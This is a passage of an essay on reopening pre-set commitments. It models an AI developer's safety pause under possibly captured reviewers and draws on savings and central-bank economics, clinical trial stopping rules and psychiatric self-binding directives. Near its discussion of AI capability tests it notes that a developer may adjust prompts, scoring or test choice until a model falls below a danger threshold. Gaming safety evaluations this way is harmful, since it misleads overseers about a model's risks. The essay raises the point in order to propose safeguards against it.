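Suppose instead that the developer reopens the trigger, commissions a review, and does what the reviewers recommend. Honest reviewers are right 90 percent of the time, whether the model is dangerous or safe. They wrongly clear a dangerous model with probability 0.3 × 0.1, which adds 3 to the expected loss, and wrongly reject a safe one with probability 0.7 × 0.1, which adds 1.4. The total is 4.4, less than a third of the expected loss from always pausing. On Good's assumptions, the developer clearly should reopen the trigger.

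Now let b be the probability that the review is captured, meaning that people who want to proceed control its verdict, so that the reviewers say "safe" whatever they find. A captured review leads to the same result as always proceeding and costs 30. The expected cost of reopening is therefore

(1 − b) × 4.4 + b × 30 = 4.4 + 25.6b.

The expected loss from following the review, 4.4 + 25.6b, equals the fixed pause's 14 when the chance of capture, b, is 9.6 / 25.6 = 0.375. If b is any higher, holding the trigger is better than following the review. A developer might do better by paying for a more independent review. If spending 2 on a review cuts b to 0.1, the total loss is 2 + 4.4 + 2.56 = 8.96, compared with 14 for the fixed pause and 17.2 for a free review with an even chance of capture. At that level of independence, the developer could spend up to about 7 on the review before a fixed pause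 became the better choice.

In this calculation, whoever receives the verdict acts on it without question. An outsider who knew b could instead discount a "safe" verdict and keep the pause whenever capture was too likely. She should stop believing "safe" at the same threshold, b = 0.375, so if she could ignore the review, she would never do worse than 14, as Good's theorem implies. Binding helps only when the person who receives the verdict can't be relied on to discount it, perhaps because the pressure that captured the reviewers has captured that person too.

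The direction of the bias also matters. Reviewers who always say "dangerous" produce a loss of 14, the same as the fixed pause, so if the review itself adds no loss, any chance that they are honest makes it worth having. A review biased towards caution may miss a chance to end a pause, but it can't do worse than the fixed pause.

### What drives the answer

The result is sensitive to the probability of danger. If that probability is below one in six, always proceeding has a lower expected loss than always pausing, and even a wholly captured review is better than a fixed pause. If it rises to 0.5, the expected loss is 10 for the fixed pause and 6 for an honest review, and the developer should hold the trigger once b exceeds about 0.09. So when a threshold is set so low that most models crossing it are harmless, there is little reason to make it binding, however dishonest the reviewers are.

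The tipping point for b also depends on how accurate the review is. It falls from 0.375 to about 0.25 if honest reviewers are right only 80 percent of the time, and to about 0.05 if they are right only 70 percent of the time. A good test that somebody might have tampered with can therefore be a stronger reason to reopen than a poor test that nobody has tampered with.

The cost of pausing depends partly on what people expect. Suppose pausing a safe model costs 20 if customers believe the trigger will be enforced, but 60 if they doubt it and build their businesses around the new model before the verdict arrives. In the second case, always pausing costs 42, while always proceeding still costs 30. Anyone who compares the two fixed policies at that point will choose to proceed, much as the government builds levees once the houses are there.

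The size of the harm affects the comparison most. The table shows the results for different levels of harm from proceeding with a dangerous model, with the other figures unchanged. The smallest harm might correspond to a model that the developer can withdraw as soon as trouble starts, and the largest to a model whose weights have been published.

| Cost of proceeding with a dangerous model | Always pause | Honest review | Captured review | Holding is better once b exceeds |
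|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 14 | 2.6 | 12 | never |
| 100 | 14 | 4.4 | 30 | 0.375 |
| 200 | 14 | 7.4 | 60 | 0.13 |
| 420 | 14 | 14 | 126 | 0 |

If the harm from a dangerous model is set at 40, the developer should always reopen. At 420, an honest review is no better than a fixed pause, because reviewers still miss one dangerous model in ten and each one does so much harm. Above 420, keeping the fixed pause is better than following reviewers who are right 90 percent of the time, even if they are incorruptible.

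Evidence about severe harms can still be worth considering, but it has to meet a higher standard before anyone acts on it. At the same level of 420, reviewers who were right 99 percent of the time would reduce the loss from 14 to 1.4.

The table does not account for how irreversible harm makes it more valuable to wait for evidence. A developer that pauses today can still release the model next month, but it cannot take back weights it has published. If better evidence is coming, the pause preserves the chance to use it. This is a strong reason to keep the trigger binding until the evidence arrives, but a weak reason to keep it binding afterwards. A permanent ban would also prevent the developer from acting on later evidence.

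Nobody will know b as precisely as the example assumes. The people best placed to estimate it are often inside the organisation, and they may be the wrong people to ask if the review is captured. Anyone using the calculation must also estimate the harm, and that estimate could move the answer from one end of the table to the other. The arithmetic can still help people find where they disagree. Two people arguing over whether to hold a trigger may agree that the evidence is good and disagree only about who controls the reviewers, or only about whether a mistake could be reversed.

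### Freedom above a floor

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) examines the middle ground between the fixed response and the fresh decision discussed so far. In its model, a person plans her savings knowing that she will later learn more about her needs but will also be tempted to overspend. She can decide which options to leave open to her later self instead of fixing the amount she must save.

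In their model she divides a sum y between spending now, c, and saving, k. Her need for money now is θ, which she learns only when she has to choose. Judged in advance, a choice is worth θU(c) + W(k), where U and W measure the benefits of spending and saving. When she chooses, she maximises θU(c) + βW(k) instead, with β below 1. The gap 1 − β measures the strength of the temptation to spend.

The trade-off exists only because nobody else can observe θ. If an outsider could verify her need, she could write a contract that allowed exactly the right spending in each case. Without that verification, a rule that lets her respond to real needs also lets her claim needs she doesn't have.

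The main result is that the best arrangement includes a minimum level of savings that the later self cannot go below. Dividing her later objective by β shows that she behaves as her earlier self would if her need were θ/β. As long as she might really have had a need of θ/β, her choice could be honest. If θ/β exceeds the greatest possible need, nothing she learned could justify her choice, so there is no reason to allow it.

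Suppose that she has 100 to divide, that every need from 0.5 to 1.5 is equally likely, that U and W are logarithms, and that β is 0.8. At the greatest need, her earlier self would want her to save 40, but she would choose to save only 35. A wish to save less than 40 is therefore never justified. The best floor is higher still, at about 44, because the people who would like to save less than that have an average need of 1.25, and the earlier self would choose 44 for that need. This floor makes a person in the greatest need save more than the 40 she should, because she can't be told apart from others who merely claim to be in her position.

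She can choose how much to save above the floor, so she can still give in to temptation somewhat. When her need to spend is smallest, she saves about 62, though her earlier self would have wanted 67. If the temptation is stronger, with β at 0.7, the floor rises to about 46.

A floor is the whole of the best arrangement only under a condition on how the needs are distributed. Roughly, great needs must not become rare too suddenly. If f(θ) is the density of needs, the condition is

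θf′(θ)/f(θ) ≥ −(2 − β)/(1 − β)

for needs up to the point where the floor takes effect. The example meets it easily, since its density is flat. Where the condition fails, Amador and colleagues show that she can do better by also removing some of the options above the floor.

Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* later corrected two of the original paper's propositions. It showed that the best arrangement can include "money burning", an option that deliberately wastes some of a person's resources, even for people in the greatest need. The waste is useful because someone with a real emergency may accept a loss that someone who is only tempted would not.

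The same mathematics applies to a government that knows more than its citizens about the value of public services but always wants to spend more than they do, except that the floor on savings becomes a cap on spending. Halac and Yared extended the approach to a government that privately observes shocks that persist from year to year. They begin by observing that a fiscal constitution cannot prescribe a policy for every contingency, which is why some discretion may be worth having despite the government's bias toward spending.

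Applied to a safety trigger, the model supports letting the people in charge make small departures but refusing requests that go further than any plausible evidence could support. It also gives them a reason to make their evidence checkable, since the trade-off arises only because one side can see facts that the other can't. But the model assumes that the trigger's author knows the range of possible needs. If something happens that she thought impossible, like the rock in Odysseus's channel, a floor based on the old range may be set at the wrong level.

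### A rule that can be overridden at a price

In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann modeled a different compromise for monetary policy. A government can resist the temptation to create surprise inflation by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. This lowers average inflation, but the banker also does too little when a shock hits output. In Lohmann's model, the government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker but incurs a penalty for using it.

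As a simplified example, suppose a shock has size z, the banker's response falls short of the best one by z/2, and society's loss is the square of that shortfall. Dismissing the banker causes a loss of 4 but lets the government respond as it likes.

- When z is 3, the shortfall is 1.5 and the loss is 2.25. Dismissal would cost more than it saved, so the banker does as he pleases.
- When z is 6, a shortfall of 3 would lose society 9. The government would gain 5 by dismissing the banker. He foresees this and does more, reducing the shortfall to 2 and the loss to 4, at which point dismissal no longer pays.

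The government never has to override the central banker. He follows his own policy in ordinary times and gives way in extreme ones, because everybody knows how much the government would lose by overriding him. If it would lose nothing, it would step in at the first temptation, and the public would expect inflation again. If it would lose too much, the banker could ignore even a catastrophe. Lohmann found that a government does better when it can choose both the banker's preferences and how much it would lose by overriding him than when it appoints a banker nobody can overrule.

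A penalty for breaking a rule separates good reasons from bad ones only if the rule-breaker has more to gain from breaking it in an emergency than from giving in to temptation. This is plausible in monetary policy, since the gain from a little surprise inflation is modest compared with the harm of a severe recession. For a company, the temptation to release a model may be larger than any penalty it could agree to, and it may be greatest when a rival is close, whether or not the evidence about danger has changed. The company would then accept the penalty and release the model. A floor of the kind in Amador and colleagues' model does not have this weakness, but it allows no exception for someone who has discovered something that nobody else can check. A penalty collected afterwards also cannot repair irreversible harm.

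The penalty for breaking a commitment has to fall on the person who makes the decision, and it has to be impossible for anyone else to cancel it or make up for it. If a government can pass a law forgiving its own penalty, the temptation to break the commitment becomes a temptation to pass that law.

People who make a commitment also have a motive to set the penalty for breaking it too low. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, observed that abandoning a stronger commitment to an exchange rate carries a larger penalty, and that this is a key reason why policymakers hold back from strong commitments. Policymakers who expect to learn a great deal in the next few years have good reason to want an easy exit, but those who expect to be tempted to break the commitment also want one, for worse reasons.

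## How clinical trials separate new evidence from pressure to stop

Many of the people involved in a clinical trial have reasons to act on new evidence before the trial ends. A company wants its drug on sale. Doctors who think the drug works dislike giving half their patients a placebo. To keep these pressures out of the decision, the designers of a large trial usually write down before it starts which results would justify stopping, and ask a committee with no stake in the drug to check the results against those criteria.

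### Repeated testing

Suppose a drug does nothing. Researchers call a difference between the drug and the placebo significant at the 5 percent level if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5 percent of the time. If they test once, at the end, their risk of a false finding is 5 percent. The risk is higher if they also test during the trial and stop at the first significant result, because each extra test is another opportunity to mistake a chance difference for a real effect.

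In 1969 the statisticians Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how much repeated testing raises the chance of a false finding. For tests at the 5 percent significance level, a table in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) puts that chance at 8 percent with two equally spaced tests, 14 percent with five, 19 percent with ten and 53 percent with a thousand. With no limit on the number of tests, a false finding is certain. Five unrelated tests would give 23 percent, but the chance is lower in a trial because each test includes the data from earlier ones, so the results tend to agree.

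The harm comes from stopping at the first result that passes the usual threshold for significance, not from looking at the data. This is consistent with Good's theorem that free evidence cannot be expected to hurt someone who uses it properly, because stopping that way is a poor use of the evidence. Bayesian statisticians, who start from an estimate of how likely the drug is to work and update it as data arrive, can in principle look as often as they like.

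The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts Bayesian methods. But FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline that regulators from several regions prepared through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), says Bayesian trials should limit false findings too. A regulator has to judge trials run by many companies, each hoping its drug works, and a fixed limit on false findings is easier to check than each company's starting beliefs.

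### A bar that starts high

Trials usually correct for this by requiring stronger results at each look, so that the risk over the whole trial stays at 5 percent. Statisticians measure a result by Z, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error (roughly, the size of difference that chance tends to produce). A single test needs a Z of more than 1.96 in either direction. *Statistical considerations for stopping systemic lupus erythematosus clinical trials earlier* explains that every cut-off has to be higher when there are several looks.

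Stuart Pocock proposed using the same higher bar every time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 a bar that starts very high and comes down. In the form that *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* sets out, their bar is inversely proportional to the square root of the information collected so far. With K equally spaced looks, the bar at look k is therefore

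c × √(K/k),

where the designers choose c to keep the overall risk at 5 percent. For five looks, c is 2.04.

| Look | Share of the data | Pocock's bar | O'Brien and Fleming's bar | Chance of passing O'Brien and Fleming's bar at that look if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 | 2.28 | 2.3% |
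| 5 | 100% | 2.41 | 2.04 | 4.1% |

A Z of 2.5 would be enough to end the trial at the first look under Pocock's rule, but not until the fourth under O'Brien and Fleming's. O'Brien and Fleming's final threshold is also close to 1.96, so a trial that runs to the end loses very little by having looked early. In simulations of online experiments, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that adding one early look with these boundaries raised the maximum sample from 500 to between 502 and 519, depending on the design.

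There are other reasons to be strict early on. Trials that stop early for benefit tend to do so when the data are at their most extreme, so they overstate how well the drug works. Because they also follow fewer patients for less time, they may miss side effects.

### The data monitoring committee

A trial also needs someone to compare its results with the stopping boundary. FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) recommends a data monitoring committee for trials that compare rates of death or serious illness. FDA's proposed replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), was still a draft in July 2026.

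Most committees consist of doctors from the relevant specialties and at least one statistician. Some add an ethicist, or a person who has the disease but is not in the trial. Three members can be enough. FDA advises sponsors (the companies or agencies responsible for trials) not to appoint the trial's own investigators or anyone with a serious financial conflict. It also warns that people with strong views about the treatment may be unable to judge the data objectively.

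The committee sees data on deaths, side effects and other outcomes for each treatment group. A statistician, preferably from outside the sponsor, prepares these figures and presents them in a closed session. The sponsor normally sees only an open report on matters such as recruitment, dropouts and late data. If investigators knew that the drug was doing better, they might enrol different patients or watch them differently, and nobody could correct for this afterwards.

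Keeping interim results from the sponsor also makes some changes to the trial more credible. Suppose another study reports that the drug works poorly in people over 70. A sponsor that hasn't seen the interim results can stop enrolling older patients without anyone suspecting that it is trying to rescue a failing trial. So FDA prefers that people who haven't seen those results propose any changes to a trial's size, endpoints or entry criteria. But if the new evidence points to a possible danger, the committee may have to look at the interim results to judge whether the drug's benefits still justify the risk.

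The sponsor usually appoints the committee, which only advises. If the sponsor chose compliant members, the review could lose its independence, and patients might be worse off than under a fixed rule.

### When the committee may depart from the rule

Committees usually recommend stopping once the results cross a boundary for benefit, but FDA doesn't require this and expects them to use their own judgement. For example, a drug may be clearly effective while a worrying side effect is just beginning to appear. The committee has much more freedom to continue past the boundary than to stop for benefit before reaching it, because stopping early increases the risk of a false finding and may leave a result that nobody can interpret. Continuing past the boundary doesn't increase the risk of a false finding.

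A trial's data monitoring committee usually needs less proof to recommend stopping for harm than for benefit. It can also recommend a milder step, such as a lower dose, extra screening or a warning to participants.

Trials may also stop for futility, when the drug looks unlikely to prove effective however long they run. A futility rule can be binding or non-binding. In an invented trial with one look halfway through and a 2.5 percent risk of wrongly finding a benefit, the final bar is 1.96 without a futility rule. Suppose the company promises to stop if Z is below 1 at the halfway look. Stopping then prevents some false successes, because some trials of useless drugs would have recovered from a poor start. The company can therefore lower the final bar to about 1.85 and keep the risk at 2.5 percent. But if it uses the lower bar and continues even when Z is below 1, the risk rises to about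 3.2 percent.

Under a non-binding rule, the final threshold stays at 1.96, so the company can continue the trial despite a futility signal without raising the risk of a false positive above 2.5 percent. The company forgoes the slightly lower threshold that a binding rule would allow, but stays free to respond to what it learns. FDA's draft generally favours non-binding rules because deciding whether a trial is futile often depends on safety data and other results that the rule leaves out.

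### Clofibrate in the Coronary Drug Project

The Coronary Drug Project tested five drugs that affect fats in the blood. It ran at 53 clinics from 1966 to 1975 and, according to *Fifteen year mortality in Coronary Drug Project patients*, enrolled 8,341 men aged 30 to 64 who had already had a heart attack. Washington University in St. Louis lists a data and safety monitoring committee among the bodies that oversaw the trial.

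The Coronary Drug Project stopped dextrothyroxine and two doses of oestrogen early because they were doing harm. Clofibrate, another drug in the trial, seemed at first to be saving lives. The project's researchers later recounted that the difference in deaths between clofibrate and placebo passed the 5 percent significance level at several early looks. The committee knew that repeated testing makes a chance finding more likely, and let the trial continue. The difference then faded. Within five years, 20.0 percent of the 1,103 men on clofibrate had died, compared with 20.9 percent of the 2,789 on placebo.

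The O'Brien-Fleming boundary appeared four years after the trial ended, so the committee had to resist the early results by judgement alone. This took some courage, because if clofibrate had worked, men on placebo would have died for lack of it while the committee waited. People retell the story because waiting turned out well, so it can't show how often waiting is right. The repeated-testing figures, which were available to the committee from 1969, are better evidence for that.

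A false finding that clofibrate worked could have harmed patients as well as wasted money. In another trial, which tested whether the drug could prevent heart disease in people who did not already have it, more people died on clofibrate than on placebo, according to Veeva's *Coronary Drug Project Mortality Surveillance*, a copy of a registry entry.

### The hormone trial that stopped in 2002

The Women's Health Initiative, a US government research programme, gave 16,608 women past the menopause either oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. The researchers hoped the hormones would prevent coronary heart disease and watched for breast cancer as the main possible harm. *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how the monitoring board set its rule and then used it.

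Before settling the rule, statisticians gave the board members sets of invented results, some better than expected and some worse. For each set, the members said whether they would stop the trial, continue it or could not decide. The statisticians then set boundaries to match these judgements, using O'Brien and Fleming's method for 15 planned looks at the data. They allowed a 5 percent risk of wrongly finding a benefit but 10 percent for harm, because the volunteers were broadly healthy and needed more protection from the treatment than from missing out on it. The board could stop the trial for harm only if the results for one disease crossed their boundary and a global index of serious illnesses and deaths also pointed towards overall harm.

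The designers also expected the hormones to act slowly, so their tests gave little weight to early differences. For cancer, the weight rose from zero to full over ten years. In 1998 a separate trial in women with heart disease reported extra coronary disease in the first year of treatment, and the Initiative's own data showed something similar. The weighted tests could hardly detect this early increase, so the board asked for its reports to include unweighted tests as well. Other proposals, such as redefining the outcomes it monitored, were rejected because they were prompted mainly by the trial's own results and adopting them would probably have raised the risk of a false finding.

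By early 2000 the unweighted test statistics for heart disease and stroke had passed 1.96 in the direction of harm, but neither disease had crossed its boundary. The board kept the trial going and recommended telling the participants about the risks.

The tenth analysis, in spring 2002, found invasive breast cancer in 160 of the 8,506 women on hormones and 116 of the 8,102 on placebo. The weighted Z for breast cancer was −3.19, past the boundary of −2.32, and the global index was −1.62, past its limit of −1.00. When statisticians checked again with two more months of data, the Z for breast cancer was −2.92, still past the boundary. On 31 May the board unanimously recommended stopping, about three years early, and the director of the sponsoring institute agreed.

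The decision depended on the weighting, because the unweighted Z for breast cancer in the tenth analysis was only −2.05, which would not have crossed the boundary. Some critics doubted the cancer finding when it came out, partly because the published analysis was unweighted and its range of plausible effects started at no increase in risk. The statisticians had chosen the weights before the trial produced any results, on the assumption that cancers take years to develop. If they had chosen them in 2002, the critics would have had good reason to be suspicious.

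A parallel trial gave oestrogen alone to women who had had a hysterectomy. By late 2003 its stroke result was −2.54, short of the boundary of −2.79, and the board could not agree on what to do. The institute appointed a second committee to review the results. It stopped the trial in February 2004 because of the strokes and the lack of any benefit to the heart, although no boundary had been crossed. The institute had set out to support the treatment with this trial, so wishful thinking is unlikely to have driven the decision to stop.

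### Three questions to ask of a new result

These cases suggest three questions for anyone who wants to reopen a pre-set trigger. Did the people who wrote the rule foresee this kind of result? Who produced it? Would the same people have accepted it if it had supported the opposite conclusion?

Clofibrate's early lead fails the first question. Anyone who looks repeatedly at a trial should expect an occasional lead by chance, so this one was no reason to relax the standard of proof. The 1998 heart findings pass because they contradicted an assumption behind the weighted tests. In a similar example from FDA's draft, researchers plan to choose between two doses by how well they work, but the higher dose has an unexpected safety problem. The draft generally favours methods that allow departures from the plan in such cases, and says the plan should describe in advance what might justify one.

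People can make almost any result look unforeseen by describing it in enough detail. The hormone trial's board had planned for an excess of breast cancer, though nobody had predicted 160 cases against 116. Rule-writers can also plan for surprises without knowing what they will be, which is why the board monitored "death from other causes."

The 1998 findings also came from researchers running a different trial, who had no reason to help the Initiative out of a difficulty. There is more reason for doubt when a sponsor reanalyses its own disappointing data and finds a success. But interested parties are sometimes right, and insiders often notice a problem first. A sensible response is to have someone else check the result, or to collect more data under the existing rule, as the statisticians did in 2002.

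The question about results pointing the other way needs care because trials deliberately demand less proof of harm than of benefit. That difference is fair only if the designers set it beforehand and can explain it, rather than inventing it after seeing the result. People are also poor judges of what they would have done in the opposite case, so the board's exercise with invented results helped by getting answers before anyone had a real result to defend. Many trials go further by having deaths and heart attacks classified by reviewers who don't know which treatment the patient received and so can't tell which side their decision will help.

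### Where the comparison with AI tests fails

A developer could ask the same questions about evidence that an AI model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, but it could not simply reuse the trials' stopping boundaries. O'Brien and Fleming's formula depends on the share of the data collected so far, so a trial has to plan its full size in advance. An AI developer can always run another test with a different prompt or better tools, so its testing has no natural end.

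AI developers also have no agreed endpoint. Doctors may disagree about what caused a death, but they can count deaths. Developers have to rely on substitutes, such as a model's answers to biology questions, and may have to act as if a model has reached a threshold while still unsure whether it has. Someone who dislikes the result can dispute whether the substitute measures the danger at all.

AI developers also replace tests that have become too easy, and each new model is a different product, so a series of scores doesn't accumulate into one body of evidence as a trial's data do. The hormone trial compared the same diseases in the same women at every interim analysis.

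Repeated attempts also mean something different in AI testing than in drug trials. If a drug does nothing, a benefit that appears at the hundredth look is a fluke, but a finding that a model gives dangerous help once in a hundred attempts may be real, because a determined person can also try a hundred times. The greater worry is that a developer will keep adjusting the prompts, the scoring or the choice of tests until the model falls below the threshold. To guard against this, the developer could publish its test plan beforehand, report every run, and let an outside group do the scoring.

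## Ulysses contracts in mental health law and who is fit to reopen them

A Ulysses contract is an instruction that someone gives while competent and wants others to follow even if she objects later, when she is not competent. Clinicians usually call it a self-binding directive. Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, describe it as a special type of psychiatric advance directive, in which a person consents ahead of time to involuntary admission and treatment during a future crisis. Unlike a trial's monitoring committee, which judges whether a result is sound, a psychiatrist holding such a directive has to judge the patient's competence, because the person objecting to it is the one who wrote it.

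Bipolar disorder is the usual example. People often lose the ability to make decisions about treatment during a severe episode and regain it afterwards. Advocates have promoted self-binding since the 1970s because treatment that starts too late can leave someone with ruined finances, a lost job or worse.

### From signature to discharge

The Washington State Legislature's *Mental Health Advance Directives* (2023) is a detailed law on these documents. Suppose Anna, a teacher with bipolar disorder, wants to use it.

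The patient signs the directive while she is well, before a notary or two adult witnesses who know her and declare that she did not seem incapacitated or under pressure. Her relatives, partner, treating clinicians and anyone who would profit from her treatment cannot be witnesses. She must also state whether she wants to be able to revoke the directive while incapacitated. The law accepts either answer because the legislature found that people with these disorders disagree about it.

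Anna can have the directive take effect either immediately, or when she loses capacity, or when signs she has listed appear. She lists three nights without sleep and a sudden urge to spend her savings, and she consents to up to 14 days in hospital.

The signs alone don't allow anyone to admit Anna against her will, and somebody first has to ask for an assessment of her capacity. Two professionals can do this. At least one must have psychiatric or psychological training, and at least one must examine her in person. Anna can ask for a court to decide instead. The assessors have 48 hours, and until they finish, nobody may treat her without her consent unless another law allows it. If they miss the deadline, she legally counts as having capacity.

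If a patient is found to lack capacity, and she chose in her directive not to be able to revoke it, the hospital can admit her even if she refuses. Staff must first record that she needs inpatient care and that nothing less restrictive would do. Any agent she has appointed to decide for her must also consent. Staff reassess her capacity within 120 hours, or sooner if she seems to have recovered, and she can ask a court to release her. The hospital must release her within 14 days unless she regains capacity and agrees to stay, or staff can detain her under ordinary civil commitment law.

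Anna's directive can get her into hospital over a spoken refusal. But if she then asks to leave and also acts on it, for example by walking to the door with her bag, the hospital must discharge her and, unlike Odysseus's crew, may not restrain her. Only civil commitment could keep her there.

Once she has capacity, Anna can revoke the directive in writing without giving a reason. She can also accept a different treatment on one occasion and leave the directive in force.

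### Who may revoke, and when

Washington applies the opposite rule to its general health care directive, which people use mainly to refuse life support. According to USLegal, a website that publishes legal forms, the signer can revoke that directive at any time, whatever her mental state, even by tearing it up. The two rules make sense together if we consider which mistake would be worse. A confused patient who cancels a refusal of life support stays alive and can be asked again, but a manic patient who cancels her consent to treatment may go untreated through the episode she was worried about.

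The Netherlands also allows self-binding. Dutch psychiatric directives have centred on requests for treatment since 2008, according to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, a comparison of three European countries, sets out the procedure. A person aged 16 or over writes the directive with her clinician, and an independent physician confirms that she has capacity. The directive must describe the circumstances that call for compulsory treatment, what the treatment is, how long it may last and when it must stop. It records her consent to compulsory care, and objecting during the crisis does not cancel that consent. But legal authorisation can take more than four weeks, by which time she may have done the damage she wanted to prevent.

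Dutch law gives a patient's advance refusal of treatment less protection than her advance consent. Her consent can prevail even if she later refuses, but clinicians can treat her despite an advance refusal if she poses a risk of serious harm and meets the other criteria for involuntary treatment.

England and Wales have no statutory self-binding directive. Adults can make legally binding refusals of treatment for physical illness, but *The Mental Health Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Hill Dickinson, explains that similar refusals of mental health treatment have lacked statutory force for people subject to the Mental Health Act 1983. The *Mental Health Act 2025* will introduce "advance choice documents", in which someone with capacity records her decisions, wishes or feelings about a future admission or treatment, in case she lacks capacity when the time comes. Health bodies will have to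 help people write them. Under the new section, a patient's advance consent does not create a power to detain her.

The Act does strengthen refusals. According to DAC Beachcroft, another law firm, doctors will need a certificate from a second doctor and a "compelling reason" to override a valid advance refusal of medication, except in emergencies. A compelling reason essentially means that the patient has also refused every alternative. But the section on advance choice documents was not yet in force in May 2026. Rethink Mental Illness' *The Mental Health Act 2025* reports that the government plans to phase in the main changes over ten years, starting in 2027 at the earliest.

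### Hargrave v. Vermont

Nancy Hargrave, who had paranoid schizophrenia, wanted to bind her doctors not to treat her. In 1997 she twice faced proceedings over whether the state hospital could medicate her against her will. She was found competent to refuse in the first but not in the second, and staff then medicated her over her objection although there was no emergency. In April 1999, while out of hospital, she signed a durable power of attorney for health care in which she refused all antipsychotic drugs and electroconvulsive therapy. She sued Vermont 13 days later.

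She challenged Act 114, which Vermont had passed in 1998. It let doctors ask a family court to set aside a refusal like hers if the patient had been committed for mental illness or was a prisoner whom a court had found mentally ill. The doctors first had to follow the refusal for 45 days. If the patient had not improved significantly and was still incompetent, the court could order medication without considering the document any further. The Act in effect allowed a patient's earlier decision to be reopened after doctors had followed it and seen the result.

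In *Hargrave v. Vermont* (2003), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit upheld an order blocking these provisions because they discriminated against people with mental illness. If a physical illness or injury had made someone equally incompetent, others could set aside her document only through a probate court that appointed a guardian to protect her interests.

Vermont argued that everyone covered by Act 114 was dangerous. The judges replied that some patients had been committed only as a danger to themselves, and that each finding of danger was made at commitment, at least 45 days before anyone could override the patient's earlier instructions. Weeks in hospital might have reduced the danger, but Vermont relied on the original finding without checking again.

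The judges objected that one group's directives were easier to override than everyone else's. In a footnote, they noted that Vermont could still require greater competence from people signing directives, or let courts override any incompetent person's directive when following it would substantially burden the state's interests. Hargrave had revoked her directive by the time they ruled.

### What researchers have tested

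Research on self-binding is less developed than research on advance planning, and the main evidence is a survey of opinions. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, used a questionnaire that the charity Bipolar UK had sent to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in 2017. Only 5.6 percent completed it. Among the 932 respondents with a self-reported clinical diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77 percent thought it a good idea for a care plan to hold even if its author no longer agreed with it during an episode, and 10 percent thought it a bad one.

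The researchers then analysed 565 written explanations. Of these respondents, 82 percent were in favour, 7 percent ambivalent and 12 percent against. The first figure probably slightly overstates support, since ambivalent people were much less likely to write an explanation. Nearly nine in ten supporters gave the same reason, that illness distorts their thinking. But 26 of the 65 opponents said their thinking when unwell was still valid. One described mania as a happy time when they got important things done, and doubted that any psychiatrist would believe it. Others worried that they would change their minds while well and forget to update the plan.

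The survey's percentages are unreliable because the response rate was low and the question began by telling people that some thought the statement was a good idea. The survey is still good evidence that some people want to bind themselves and that others with the same diagnosis don't, which supports Washington's decision to make each signer choose. It can't show whether a directive would make them better off, because it didn't follow anyone whose clinicians used one.

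In *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022) recruited 394 adults in Lyon, Paris and Marseille who had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder and had been hospitalized against their will within the past year. They offered half the participants, chosen at random, the help of a peer worker (someone with experience of mental illness who is trained to support others) in preparing an advance directive. The rest received usual care. Over the next year, 27.0 percent of those offered help and 39.9 percent of those in usual care had at least one compulsory admission.

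It is less clear that the documents caused the difference. Only 107 of the 196 people offered help completed one, 29 used it in a crisis, and clinicians complied in 22 cases. Similar numbers of people were admitted to hospital, 70 in the peer-worker group and 79 in the other, but all 79 had at least one compulsory admission, whereas 17 of the 70 had only voluntary ones. Talking through a future crisis with a peer worker may have made some people more willing to go to hospital when they needed to. The directives had no formal legal framework in France, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when clinicians enforce a patient's earlier consent over her objection.

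The English CRIMSON trial tested joint crisis plans, which patients write with their clinical team and an independent facilitator. These plans also record wishes without binding anyone to treatment. In *Clinical outcomes of joint crisis plans to reduce compulsory treatment*, Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 569 patients of 64 community teams to be offered a plan or not. Clinicians later detained 18 percent of those offered a plan and 20 percent of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain (odds ratio 0.90, 95 percent confidence interval 0.58 to 1.39).

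An earlier English trial with 160 people had found a reduction. *Advance decision-making in mental health* suggests that clinicians' involvement explains the different results. The facilitator in the earlier trial was a senior nurse whom most of the teams knew, while CRIMSON's facilitators were less senior and unknown to the teams, and many clinicians did not engage. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known, and small trials are also more likely to produce chance findings. If it is right, a plan can fail because the people who have to carry it out never accepted it, even when nobody openly sets it aside.

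### Margo and the earlier self

Anna will probably recover and can then say whether the hospital did what she wanted. Someone with advanced dementia won't recover, so their earlier and later wishes may conflict permanently. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin and the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed about what to do in that case.

Dworkin took his example from an article by a medical student, Andrew Firlik, about Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She opened her mystery novels at random pages, painted much the same picture every day and seemed to Firlik to be one of the happiest people he knew. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin asked readers to suppose that years earlier, while competent, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's, and that she now had pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure. He asked whether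 her doctors should let her die.

Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a song, from critical interests, which concern what a person thinks makes her life go well as a whole. He argued that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own convictions. Margo can no longer do that, so in his view her present wishes are not an exercise of autonomy and cannot replace her earlier decision, which treatment would violate. He accepted that doctors might have other reasons to save somebody who was plainly enjoying her life, but they could not claim that this respected her autonomy.

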